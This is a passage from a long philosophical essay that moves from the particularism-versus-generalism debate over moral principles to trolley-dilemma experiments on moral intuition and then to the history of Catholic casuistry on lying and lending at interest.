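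Dancy objects that a rule with all these conditions no longer states Nadia's reason. She feeds the cat because she promised, not because nobody threatened her, and the absence of a threat is only an enabler. Some generalists reply that her full reason is that she freely promised to do something permissible, and that people don't bother to mention the rest. Väyrynen thinks examples alone can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the reason is in each one. The dispute makes little difference to someone writing down a moral code, who has to mention threats either way.

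### Cosmic accidents

Dancy later held that even if such rules did fit, they would be "cosmic accidents", because reasons don't have to behave regularly. This is a serious worry for codification, since a pattern that has held by luck gives no grounds to expect it to hold in the next case.

But the exceptions in Nadia's table don't seem accidental. When people promise, they choose to bind themselves, and someone who promises under threat has not really chosen. Väyrynen describes a similar explanation for inequality. Perhaps inequality is bad because it is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. If so, it might not be bad when people have less through their own choice or when it makes everyone better off, and the same explanation would cover both the rule and its exceptions. McKeever and Ridge argue more generally that whether a principle is an accident depends on what makes things good or right.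 For example, if being good were simply being a pleasure free of malice, malicious pleasures would not be good, and a principle with that exception would not be an accident.

Generalists still have to show that principles explain anything. Väyrynen notes that the utilitarian principle might only summarize many separate facts, since each right act could be right because of its own consequences. In *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism*, Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2024) responds to this kind of worry by arguing that generalizations can explain by unifying separate cases.

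Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target was Ross's view of reasons rather than regularity. Ross thought that nothing could be a reason unless some things were reasons in their own right, whatever the circumstances. Nadia's promise doesn't support Ross's view, since it loses its force in three of the four rows where she makes one. But Dancy could be right about this without giving us any reason to doubt the short rule. Schroeder also points to Jeff Horty's formal model, which treats reasons as defaults that stand unless something defeats them. In this model, general principles predict how defeaters, enablers and intensifiers behave.

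### Reasons that don't add up

Particularists combine holism with the claim that no finite formula shows how the reasons in a case produce an overall verdict. In *Particular Reasons*, Selim Berker (2007) argues that anyone who believes both has no coherent idea of what a reason is.

Particularists usually explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act. The phrase is easy to understand if reasons add up like weights, so that a reason of weight 5 for going to a party beats a reason of weight 3 for staying at home. Lechler (2012), in *Particularists' Reasons for Action*, a reply to Berker, discusses an odder formula: add the weights of two reasons, but subtract 500 if the first weight is exactly 10. Weights of 9 and 5 give a total of 14 in favour of the act. If the first weight rises to 10, the total drops to −485, and it is hard to see how the first reason still counts in favour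 of the act. This formula is at least finite. If there is no finite formula, Berker thinks that "counts in favour" is a metaphor nobody can explain. If particularists accept one, he argues, they must also accept many exceptionless principles.

Ross had no formula for conflicts either, but he was not a holist. He thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, so he could say what it contributes even when only judgment could settle what to do. In ordinary life, two good reasons for going to a party are usually better than one. Particularists can't guarantee even this, so they would struggle to explain what a reason contributes by appealing to the everyday understanding of "counts in favour".

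### Principles that allow exceptions

Even if nobody can fill in Väyrynen's blank, a moral code could still contain hedged principles, as long as the hedges mean more than "except when it isn't wrong". Many philosophers accept that biology and psychology have genuine laws with exceptions, and some think morality does too.

Holton hedges moral principles with the phrase "that's it", as in this argument: this is a killing; if something is a killing and that's it, you shouldn't do it; that's it; so you shouldn't do it. "That's it" means that no further facts and principles override the ones in the argument. If the killing is in self-defence, "that's it" is false, and a principle about self-defence applies instead. Adding a premise can never make a valid deduction invalid, yet learning about the self-defence seems to undo the conclusion. On Holton's account, the deduction remains valid but one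 of its premises is false.

Irrelevant facts are a problem for this definition. A principle about killings that happen while grass is green mentions more facts than a principle about killings, so it could count as overriding the simpler principle. Holton answers that genuine principles contain no unnecessary clauses, but he admits he hasn't worked out the details.

This clause lets Holton hold that every correct verdict follows from principles, even though no finite set of principles covers every verdict. He compares this to arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth, though each truth follows from some set of axioms. So principles can justify a verdict once someone has reached it, but they help much less in finding it, because nobody can be sure which principles to start from. Someone who applies a promise rule with Holton's clause must judge whether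 anything else matters, and can never be certain that nothing does.

Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways conditions can be abnormal. A murderer may be at the door asking for information, in which case something more important overrides the rule. Or people may be playing a game in which deception is part of the fun, so the rule has no point there even though nothing overrides it. Holton's clause deals only with overriding. To use Lance and Little's version, a person needs to understand what the rule is for and recognise abnormal situations. "Normal" can't just mean "usual". If a family spent all day playing bluffing games, most of their lies would be harmless, but lying to the neighbours about a gas leak would still be wrong.

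Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to generics, which are sentences like "Tigers have stripes" that stay true even if a few tigers have none. Some generics have far more exceptions than others. Nearly all mosquitoes have wings, but people also accept the sentence "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" even though few mosquitoes do. On Thakral's view, "pleasure is good" may have fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong". The rule against torturing babies for fun may have none, like the rule in chess that bishops move diagonally.

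The wording of a generic doesn't reveal how many exceptions it has. A woman who knows only that mosquitoes carry the virus can't conclude that the one on her arm does. Someone who knows only that stealing is wrong can't tell whether to take the coins for the ambulance. Of the three hedges, Thakral's demands the most skill, because people must already know how far to rely on each principle. They may also rely on a principle too much. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, use people's tendency to overgeneralize from generics to explain away the appeal of general moral principles. Someone who rightly accepts that stealing is wrong may wrongly conclude that every theft is wrong.

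### Does a wise person need a finite list?

McKeever and Ridge think that a complete set of principles must exist even if nobody has written it down. They begin with a claim that particularists accept, that people sometimes know what is right. People know this without having all the facts. Nadia can know that she should feed the cat without knowing what its owner had for breakfast. McKeever and Ridge argue that she couldn't be justified on such limited information unless some hedged principle were true, such as "promises count, other things being equal."

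McKeever and Ridge then consider a person with practical wisdom, who can judge correctly in new circumstances as long as she has all the facts. If holism is true, she must notice the reasons, check for anything that might defeat them, and check for anything that might defeat those defeaters. She couldn't do this if there were infinitely many things to check. So they conclude that the possible reasons and defeaters must be finite and fairly few, and that exceptionless principles could cover them. The wise person may grasp these principles only implicitly.

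McKeever and Ridge (2007) point out in *Turning on Default Reasons* that, on the alternative view, an enormous range of things can be reasons. Some particularists try to make this manageable by saying that certain facts are reasons by default. Väyrynen contrasts pain, which may need no special explanation for being bad, with wearing red shoelaces, which is bad only in unusual circumstances, such as when they are a signal to an accomplice in a crime.

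Schroeder doubts both steps of McKeever and Ridge's argument. People often draw reasonable general conclusions from limited evidence, for example about the colour of swans after seeing a hundred white ones. He thinks such conclusions can be justified even when no true hedged principle links the evidence to them. And particularists can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anyone could judge every possible situation correctly. Schroeder admits that people's ability to judge what happens in fiction gives this part of the argument better support.

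His best objection is about ordinary knowledge. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be evidence for anything else, and that almost anything can undermine that evidence. Yet people still know things. Nadia knows the cat is in the kitchen because she can hear it, even though she has no finite list of the other things that could be making the sound, such as another cat, a recording or a child imitating a cat. If she can know where the cat is without such a list, it is unclear why she would need one to know that she ought to feed it.

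McKeever and Ridge could say that moral knowledge differs from other knowledge in this respect, but they would have to show why. A wise person might also simply be someone who judges well in most situations but sometimes fails in very strange ones. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that a complete set of principles exists. A wise person might still be unable to write it out, just as most native speakers can't write a grammar of their language.

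### Trusting a particularist

Hooker makes a practical argument that strangers need general rules to trust each other. Suppose a farmer is about to help his neighbour, whom Hooker calls Patty, bring in her crop, and she promises to help with his next month. Without the deal, both will go bankrupt. Neither the courts nor concern for her reputation will make her keep her word, so he can rely only on her morality. He knows only that she is a particularist and always does what she thinks is right. The farmer could make the same deal with Gerry, who accepts principles like Ross's and believes that a promise always counts unless it is immoral or was obtained by coercion or deception.

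Hooker thinks the farmer should choose Gerry. Gerry would break his promise to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. A one-in-a-million risk to the relative would be too small to justify breaking it and a one-in-two risk would be enough, but it isn't clear where the threshold lies between them. Still, the farmer knows roughly what could lead Gerry to break his promise, whereas any fact at all might turn out to cancel Patty's.

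Hooker argues that if particularism and Ross's view are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer the one that lets strangers trust each other. He does not claim that Patty would decide wrongly, and he grants that someone who never broke a promise would be even more reliable than Gerry but would sometimes act badly. A particularist can object that this argument shows which view would be useful for people to hold, not which one is true.

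The comparison is also a little unfair to Patty, because the farmer knows which principles Gerry accepts. If he knew only that Gerry believed in general principles, he couldn't rule out "Never help anyone else with a harvest". And if he knew that Patty had kept every promise for thirty years, he would happily make the deal with her. Hooker says that his own particularist friends are thoroughly dependable, but suggests that people like them may really live by the principles they reject. Even so, stated rules have an advantage whoever is right about reasons, because Gerry can quickly tell a stranger what he regards as binding and Patty can't.

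In *Debunking Moral Generalism*, a defence of particularism, Sukristiono (2025) accepts that principles seem to make people trustworthy. But he adds that we all know of situations where it is best to break a promise, and asks whether the principles are necessary.

Many particularists go further and argue that principles do harm. David McNaughton calls them "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", and Dancy thinks that people who rely on them may go wrong. Someone with a rule in mind may look only for the features it mentions. A nurse who has learned always to answer patients' questions truthfully might give a frightened man his exact odds without noticing that he wanted her to sit down with him. Dancy still wants people to consider past cases. If something mattered before, it might matter now, and he thinks people should look to see whether it does instead of concluding that it must.

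Väyrynen replies that a rule's simplicity can make it a good guide even if the rule is not strictly true. For example, "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" might not be exactly right, but it works well in the world people live in. Neither side has much evidence about whether people behave better with principles or without them. Dancy dismisses the idea that principles stop people from backsliding as an empirical hypothesis with little support, but the idea that principles make people inattentive also has little support.

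Dancy does take seriously the danger that people will make exceptions in their own favour. They can always find some difference between what they want to do and a plain case of duty. If it is pouring on the day Patty promised to help, she may persuade herself that the rain makes this promise different from the others. Gerry would find that harder, because rain isn't on his list of exceptions.

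## Rules people follow but cannot state in trolley experiments

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute usually test principles against their own verdicts on invented cases. In the early 2000s, psychologists at Harvard began presenting such cases to thousands of visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test. They wanted to find out which facts change people's verdicts and whether people can identify those facts.

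Their method resembles comparing the first two rows of Nadia's table, which differ only in whether the man threatens her. If someone says the promise counts in one row but not the other, the threat must have made the difference, and the researcher doesn't need to ask them for a rule about threats. But a single pair of stories may also differ in some way the researcher missed. So the researcher writes several pairs about different people and dangers, each varying the same fact, and checks whether the verdicts shift in the same direction every time.

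The most famous pair of trolley cases is badly matched. A runaway train is about to kill five people. Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Frank can stop it only by shoving a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think Denise may act, and far fewer think Frank may. But Frank touches his victim, needs the train to hit him, and creates a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these differences matters.

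### Three principles about harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), pulled some of these differences apart. They analysed answers from 332 people, who each judged 32 short scenarios on a scale where 1 meant "Forbidden", 4 "Permissible" and 7 "Obligatory". Two of the scenarios were checks on whether people were paying attention. In the other thirty, one person dies and five live. Four of those involve a runaway boxcar:

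- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, and the man's body slows it.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but he leaves it alone so that the man's body will slow the boxcar.
- Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track. The lever also happens to drop a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him.
- Frank pushes the man off the bridge himself.

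Each comparison with Evan tests one principle. Evan acts and Jeff lets the man fall, so that pair tests the action principle: causing harm by acting is worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. Evan needs the boxcar to hit the man and Dennis does not, which tests the intention principle: harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect. Frank touches the man and Evan doesn't, which tests the contact principle: harm through physical contact is worse than equal harm without it.

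The researchers wrote six pairs for each principle. In 17 of the 18 pairs, ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. The exception was a contact pair about rubble, where the average difference was only a tenth of a point.

The differences varied widely in size. A common measure of effect size, *d*, divides the average difference by how much the differences vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Across the six pairs for each principle, *d* ranged from 0.13 to 0.84 for action, from 0.15 to 0.70 for intention, and from 0.07 to 0.62 for contact. In a story about a pond, people rated the agent 1.69 points lower on the seven-point scale when he acted than when he stood by, but in a story about a switch they rated him only 0.26 points lower.

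So nobody could write these principles down as three fixed penalties and add them up. Dancy, as a holist, would expect this. A generalist could reply that some further principle explains why acting matters so much more at the pond, but the experiment doesn't identify one. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" in a modest sense, for any single factor that consistently shifts verdicts. Such a principle can show which of two acts is worse, but not whether either is permissible.

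### What people said when asked why

After the judging, the researchers showed people some of the pairs again, side by side. They reminded each person which act they had rated as more permissible and asked for a justification. They asked only about pairs where the person's verdicts had followed the principle. A justification counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the verdicts, even if the researchers had a different one in mind. The table gives the results for 526 justifications, some of which fall into more than one row.

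| Response | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their own verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify the verdicts | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

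Most people could explain why they judged Evan more harshly than Jeff, but far fewer could explain why they judged him more harshly than Dennis. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button. Others assumed the man might survive, although the story said the boxcar would hit him.

Some of these people may really have clicked the wrong button. But real slips should be equally common whichever principle a pair tests, and people gave such explanations for 9% of all the pairs they judged for intention and contact, compared with 5% for action. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people made up some of these explanations on the spot because they had no better one.

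In the contact pairs, people could usually identify the principle, but many then declined to stand by it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive", and added that this view was now hard to justify. It is unclear whether the contact principle belongs to this person's moral code. It did shape the verdicts, but people can get their own code wrong, and the remark sounds very like a correction. Including the principle in a written list of rules would make the list better at predicting first reactions but move it further from what people will defend.

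An 81% success rate doesn't show that people used the action principle when they judged. They may have spotted it later, with the two texts in front of them. Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, describe a brain-imaging study in which a region that neuroscientists associate with applying abstract rules was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful acts. The region was most active in the people who condemned the omissions. If people had been applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been most active in those who excused them most. It seems to take extra thought to treat letting someone die as seriously as killing, and treating it more lightly may not involve a rule.

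### Larger samples and other countries

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, drew on about 5,000 visitors to the same website. The visitors came from 120 countries, though mostly from English-speaking ones. To keep one answer from influencing another, the researchers compared only each person's answer to the first case they saw. 89% would let Denise turn the train, and 11% would let Frank shove the man. The effect size (*w*) was 0.78, where 0.5 counts as large.

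A better-matched pair of scenarios involves Ned and Oscar. Each can throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where a heavy obstacle will slow it and give five people time to escape. Ned's obstacle is a man, while Oscar's is an object with a man standing in front of it. Neither Ned nor Oscar touches anyone, and both redirect an existing danger. But Ned's plan works only if the train hits the man, whereas Oscar's would work just as well if the man jumped clear. Of the participants, 72% would let Oscar throw the switch and 56% would let Ned, an effect size of 0.17.

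The gap between the Denise and Frank cases is 78 points, but the gap is only 16 points when the cases differ only in what the agent intends. Cushman (2014) later called the influence of double effect on ordinary judgments "Lilliputian", even by the standards of social psychology.

A gap of 16 points would also arise if only one person in six distinguished between Ned and Oscar. When people judged both cases in one sitting, 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues suspected that the stories looked so alike that people repeated their first answer. They therefore wrote to people who had seen only one case and whose answer fitted the principle, and asked them about the other case an average of 20 weeks after the first. Only a third of the 207 who replied distinguished between the cases, even though the researchers had selected them because they might do so.

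Very few of those who made the distinction could explain it. For Ned and Oscar, only 3 of 23 people gave a sufficient justification, compared with 30% of 330 for Denise and Frank. But these figures exclude everyone who gave no answer or added assumptions to the story, which was 45 of 68 people for Ned and Oscar and 267 of 597 for Denise and Frank. Some of those excluded doubted that a man's body could stop a train, which is a good reason to forbid the shove that has nothing to do with double effect.

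Verdicts followed much the same pattern in every group the researchers could test, and people preferred Denise's act to Frank's whatever their sex, age, religion, education or nationality. Catholics did not stand out, although Thomas Aquinas first stated the doctrine of double effect and it long remained a Catholic speciality. In one sitting, 5.6% of Catholics judged Ned and Oscar differently, compared with 2.0% of Protestants and 7.2% of people with no religion.

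Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated these comparisons in *Many Labs 2*, an attempt to reproduce 28 psychology findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 held up, but they included both of Hauser's comparisons.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). Two of the dilemmas resemble Denise's and Frank's. In the third, the side track loops back, so the train would still kill the five if the man's body did not stop it. In all 42 countries, people accepted the plain side track most readily, then the loop, then the push. Countries differed in how readily people accepted any sacrifice. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. Awad and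 colleagues also found more reluctance in countries with low relational mobility, where people cannot easily replace their friends and partners and so have more to lose by alienating them.

Bence Bago led another large study, in 45 countries. According to a review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in every country were more willing to throw the switch than to push the man. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago and colleagues, 2022) also examined how the factors combine. In Western countries, using a person as a means mattered more when the agent also used his own muscular force. The evidence on this point was inconclusive for Eastern and Southern countries. Where the two factors do interact, someone who knew only their separate effects would predict their combined effect incorrectly.

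Small communities differ in how readily they accept sacrificing one person to save several. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes people in a remote valley in Papua who were less willing than Canadians to make this sacrifice, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among people in Nicaragua who live by growing their own food. It also reports that in earlier research about four-fifths of people accepted the switch and about half accepted the push, far more than the 11% who would let Frank act. The order of the cases by acceptance is stable across populations, but the share of people who accept each one varies.

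### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and a co-author of the study of Ned and Oscar, thinks such patterns reveal a moral grammar. Linguists collect native speakers' reactions to sentences and look for rules that would produce those reactions. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail proposes doing the same with verdicts on hypothetical cases. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what speakers know, and performance, which includes their slips.

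Mikhail also borrows an argument from Chomsky, who held that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with part of it. Mikhail thinks that children likewise make moral distinctions nobody has taught them, which suggests that part of the moral grammar is innate. He describes the evidence as mixed and inconclusive, and claims only "at least modest support" for the idea.

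In Mikhail's account, a verdict comes at the end of a series of unconscious steps. Applied to Ned, they go roughly like this:

1. Put the events in order. Ned throws the switch, the train turns, it hits the man, it slows down, and the five escape.
2. Work out what causes what. By throwing the switch, Ned causes the train to hit the man.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. The man's death is bad, and the escape of the five is good.
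4. Work out what Ned intends. Unless there is evidence against him, assume that he is aiming at the good effect. Whatever his plan needs in order to get there is a means, and everything else is a side effect.
5. Look for legal categories. The man has not agreed to let a train hit him, so this is battery, the legal term for harmful contact without consent.
6. Apply the rules.

Mikhail says that tacit knowledge of two rules can explain an indefinitely large class of trolley cases. One forbids intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, under which an otherwise forbidden act may be permissible if the agent does not intend the forbidden part, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no morally better option is available. Ned may not throw the switch because he intends the battery as a means. Oscar may throw it because the battery is a side effect and five lives outweigh one.

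This is the closest anyone has come to codifying trolley verdicts. It is short, and it can be applied to cases nobody has thought of yet. Steps 3 and 6 still call for moral judgment, because somebody has to decide which effects are bad, how much they matter, and what counts as a better option. This is easy with one death against five, but it would be much harder if the train were going to break five people's legs.

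The grammar also wrongly forbids Ned to act, since 56% of people would let him. If 56% of English speakers accepted a sentence, a linguist would hesitate to call it ungrammatical. Mikhail could attribute some of those verdicts to performance errors, but there seems to be no independent way to tell which people made them.

### One rule or several processes

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, explains the difference between Denise and Frank without such a rule. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, he and his colleagues found that "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to shove a man off a bridge, activated regions involved in emotion more than "impersonal" ones did. They think people forbid the shove because the thought of it alarms them. Mikhail replies, in *Any Animal Whatever*, that 22 of Greene's 25 personal scenarios describe what the law would treat as battery or murder. If so, people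 may first recognise a crime and then feel upset about it. Ned and Oscar are also a problem for Greene's explanation, because they throw the same kind of switch from the same distance.

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, suggest that the moral rule is very simple, perhaps just "it is wrong to intentionally cause harm". They attribute the complications in people's judgments to how people think about causes and intentions in general, including when no moral question is involved.

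To test this, they rewrote the dilemmas so that no one gets hurt. In one original, a man is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. In the rewritten version, he is late for the theatre and the cord knocks a rock off the cliff. Twenty people judged the originals and another twenty judged the harmless versions. The second group thought every driver had behaved perfectly well, but still said that a man who knocked a rock down had caused its fall more than a man who let it drop. They also said people intend what they use as a means more than they intend side effects, and contact made no difference to either judgment.

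In a further experiment, 500 people rated how wrongly someone had behaved in stories about plain wrongdoing, such as a burglar who knocks a barrel towards a bystander to delay a policeman. In some stories the harm was an accident, and in others an attempt to cause harm failed. The intention principle vanished for accidents and survived for failed attempts, as it should if it depends on how people judge intentions. The action principle followed the opposite pattern, as it should if it depends on judgments about causes.

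Three separate processes therefore seem to underlie the three principles: judgments of cause for action, judgments of intention for double effect, and something else, perhaps an emotional reaction, for contact. The first process may begin in infancy. Cushman and Greene report a study in which babies aged six to seven months watched a hand choose between objects. The babies expected a hand that had always chosen a ball to choose it again, but they formed no expectation about a hand that had always avoided the ball, although the evidence of a preference was just as good.

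Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, also deny that people have a special faculty for morality, but they put more weight on learning. They compare moral intuition to the skill of an experienced nurse who saw that a premature baby "just looked funny" and correctly judged that it was dangerously ill. She had learned from many earlier cases but could not state everything she had learned as a rule. The comparison is limited because a nurse can check her judgment with a blood test, while people judging Ned's case have no such test.

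If Cushman and Young are right, a moral code can be short, because it can rely mostly on the words "cause" and "intend", which people learn outside morality. The callous accountant couldn't reliably apply "Don't be cruel", but he can tell as well as anyone whether a man intended to knock over a rock. But moral verdicts also affect these judgments. When lives were at stake, people said that an agent who touched his victim had caused and intended the death more than one who didn't, a difference that disappeared when the scenario involved a rock instead of a person. An accountant who doesn't feel that pushing is worse might not call it more intentional either.

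The explanation also makes the intention principle look accidental. McKeever and Ridge hoped to show that moral principles are not accidents, by tracing their exceptions to what makes things good or right. But Cushman (2014) points out that most psychological theories treat double effect as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, which may give philosophers some reason to doubt its moral importance. They can doubt its importance for this reason and still accept that people follow it.

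### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt's interviews about incest are the best-known evidence that people reach moral verdicts first and look for reasons afterwards. As Cushman and Greene describe them, people said sex between a brother and sister was wrong because a child might have genetic defects. When the interviewer told them the sister was infertile, they said it would embarrass the family. When they learned that nobody would find out, they said the couple would regret it, but the interviewer told them the couple had enjoyed it. In the end they said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why, a response Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

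Haidt's participants could easily state a rule. "Sex between siblings is wrong" fits every verdict they gave and is simple to apply, but they couldn't defend it. Cushman and colleagues criticize Haidt's method on this point, and note that their own participants might have been just as stuck if asked why killing is worse than letting die. In the trolley studies, people often failed at the easier task of saying which difference between two stories they had responded to.

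Dumbfounding may also be less common than it appeared in the interviews. People don't necessarily believe that an act is harmless because they are told so, just as some of Hauser's participants did not believe that a man could stop a train. Edward Royzman and colleagues later raised this objection to the incest story, and reported that many participants doubted that it would end without harm. If so, those participants were sincere when they cited harm, and the interviewer had refused to accept their reason. Cushman and Greene add that people reason openly about how to minimise harm when they judge other cases, so harm is not just an excuse they use when they run out of reasons.

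Still, a striking number of interviewees went on condemning the act after giving up every argument. Some may think a ban on incest works best with no exceptions, even for the rare couple who would come to no harm. That would be a good reason, though hard to come up with during an interview.

### How the trolley rules do on the four tests

The principles are good at predicting which of two acts people will think is worse, but much less good at predicting whether people will call a given act permissible. In Hauser's sample, double effect, treated as a strict rule, predicts "forbidden" for Ned, which matches 44% of responses, and "permissible" for Oscar, which matches 72%, for an average of 58%. Always guessing "permissible" matches 56% and 72%, for an average of 64%. The rule matches 89% of responses for each of Denise and Frank, but the contact principle does equally well in those two cases.

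The three principles differ in how well they describe people's reasons. Most people recognise the action principle as their own. The contact principle matches what people do but leaves out what they think matters, more like the rule about excusing anyone who rings from a hospital. It is hard to tell whether double effect is among people's reasons, because so few could say anything useful about it. They might explain more to a skilled interviewer than they did in a box on a web page.

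None of these researchers tried to teach anyone the principles, but some participants had studied moral philosophy, where double effect is a standard topic. These participants were not significantly more likely than the others to judge Denise and Frank differently. Among the people who did, 41% of those with some philosophy could justify the difference, compared with 27% of the rest. So a course in ethics may help people explain their verdicts without changing them. Even professional philosophers' verdicts on such cases shift with the order in which they read the cases.

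The three principles only rank acts and do not set a line between permissible and forbidden, so someone with no moral judgment could not apply them. Mikhail's grammar does set that line, and the same person could follow its six steps if told which effects were bad and how much each one weighed. Those steps would forbid Ned from throwing the switch, but most people in Hauser's sample would have let him.

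## Priests and their books of cases

Catholic priests judge real conduct as part of their job, and for several centuries theologians wrote books on how to do it. Visitors to the Moral Sense Test, by contrast, judged what strangers did in invented emergencies, and few had any training.

In confession, a person tells a priest what he has done wrong. The priest asks about any important details left out, decides whether the act was a sin and how serious it was, and sets a penance, such as prayer or fasting. The priest can then grant absolution, which Catholics believe conveys God's forgiveness, or refuse it if the person won't give up the sin. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council told all adult Catholics to confess at least once a year, which gave priests many cases to judge. Many priests knew little theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy*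 describes the training of parish priests as "dismal", though uneducated people were supposed to accept their confessor's opinion.

### From Raymond to the Jesuits

Raymond of Peñafort, a Dominican friar, published a handbook on penance in about 1235. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Casuistry*, later writers followed his approach for over two hundred years. Bartholomew of Pisa, who died in 1347, arranged his topics alphabetically so that a priest could look up a sin. Many more alphabetical handbooks, or summas, followed. *Moral Dilemmas in English Confessors' Manuals* (2019) recounts that in 1520 Martin Luther burned one popular book of cases, the *Summa Angelica*, along with other books, because he thought them dangerous to the faith.

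These writers practised casuistry, the method of settling a moral question by comparing the case with clear cases that are already settled. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, historians of casuistry, date its maturity to the period from 1556 to 1656. Jesuits, members of a religious order founded in 1540, wrote many of its best-known books from that time, including Juan Azor's *Institutiones Morales* (1600) and Paul Laymann's *Theologia Moralis* (1625).

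Churchmen sometimes had to learn from laypeople before they could advise priests. When Carlo Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, was preparing his instructions for confessors, his vicar had the task of asking merchants how their financial deals worked (Vismara, 2018, *Moral Economy and the Jesuits*). This was a small example of elicitation, though the clergy took only the facts from the merchants and made the moral judgments themselves.

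### How a casuist builds up a rule

Casuists started with a rule and a case that nobody disputed, then changed the circumstances until the verdict changed. *Notes on Moral Theology* (Spohn, 1993) summarises Jonsen and Toulmin's account of this method. Casuists used a traditional list of questions to bring out the relevant facts: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means. They would ask whether a person could justifiably lie out of fear for their life, then their reputation, then their goods.

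The rule was that nobody may ever lie, even to save a life. A merchant who says a lame horse is sound has plainly broken it. Raymond considered a much harder case, which the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Mental Reservation* quotes. Murderers come to a house and ask whether the man they want to kill is inside. Raymond thought the person at the door should say nothing, and that if his silence gave the man away, only the murderers would be to blame. He could also answer ambiguously, such as by saying "He is not at home." Raymond even allowed him to say outright that the man wasn't there, if his conscience told him to.

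Later writers compared other cases with this one. A servant may tell an unwelcome visitor that his master is "not at home", meaning not at home to visitors. A priest asked about a confession may say "I do not know", because everyone understands that a priest can't repeat what he hears in confession. In both cases the listener could work out the second meaning from the words or from the speaker's position. Theologians called this wide mental reservation and agreed it was not lying.

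In the sixteenth century, Jesuits at Valladolid sent a more difficult case to Martín de Azpilcueta, an eminent canon lawyer known as Navarrus. A man called Titius had privately told a woman "I take thee for my wife" without meaning to marry her. When a judge asked whether he had said those words, Titius said he had not, silently adding "with the intention of marrying her". Navarrus ruled that Titius had not lied or committed perjury, as long as he had a good reason for his answer. Completing a statement silently in this way is called strict mental reservation, and some Catholics facing persecution in England relied on it.

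Laymann disagreed, arguing that Titius had lied because he used false words with the intention of deceiving. The judge could not have discovered the hidden half of the sentence however carefully he listened. Pope Innocent XI condemned the doctrine in 1679, and according to the Catholic Encyclopedia no Catholic theologian has defended it since.

Comparing Titius with the servant shows that the earlier answers were acceptable because the listener had a fair chance of understanding them. Raymond had not stated this condition, and his third answer to the murderers doesn't obviously meet it. Applying the finished rule still takes judgment, because a speaker may use even a wide reservation only for a good reason, and never when the questioner has a right to the plain truth. Commonweal reports that Cardinal Desmond Connell of Dublin told an abuse victim he had not lied to the media about using diocesan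 funds to settle the victim's case. He had told them that such funds *are* not used for that purpose, not that they *were* not. His words could have a second meaning, but a casuist would still have to ask whether he had any good reason to mislead the public.

### Lending at interest

The rule on lending was just as strict. A lender could take back what he had lent and nothing more, and charging for the loan itself was the sin of usury. *Usury and Interest* (Advent, 2024) explains Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century argument for this rule. Nobody can drink wine without using it up, so a seller who charged for the wine and then for drinking it would be charging twice for the same thing. People use money by spending it, so a man who lends 100 florins and demands 100 back, plus 5 for their use, is also charging twice. Aquinas relied on Aristotle's principle that the two sides of a fair exchange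 must be equal in value.

The same principle allows exceptions. If lending 100 florins causes the lender a further loss, he has given up more than 100 florins, and the borrower should make up the difference. For example, Aquinas allowed compensation when the borrower repaid late and the lender couldn't pay his own debts as a result. Theologians called such grounds for compensation extrinsic titles, because the lender was charging for something other than the loan itself.

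But suppose the lender would have put the 100 florins into a cargo of wool and made 8. Aquinas did not let him charge for the lost profit, because he would be selling something he didn't yet have and might never get. Elsewhere, Aquinas wrote that someone who steals the seeds from another man's field owes him something for the lost harvest, but less than its full value. Later writers treated lost profit in a similar way.

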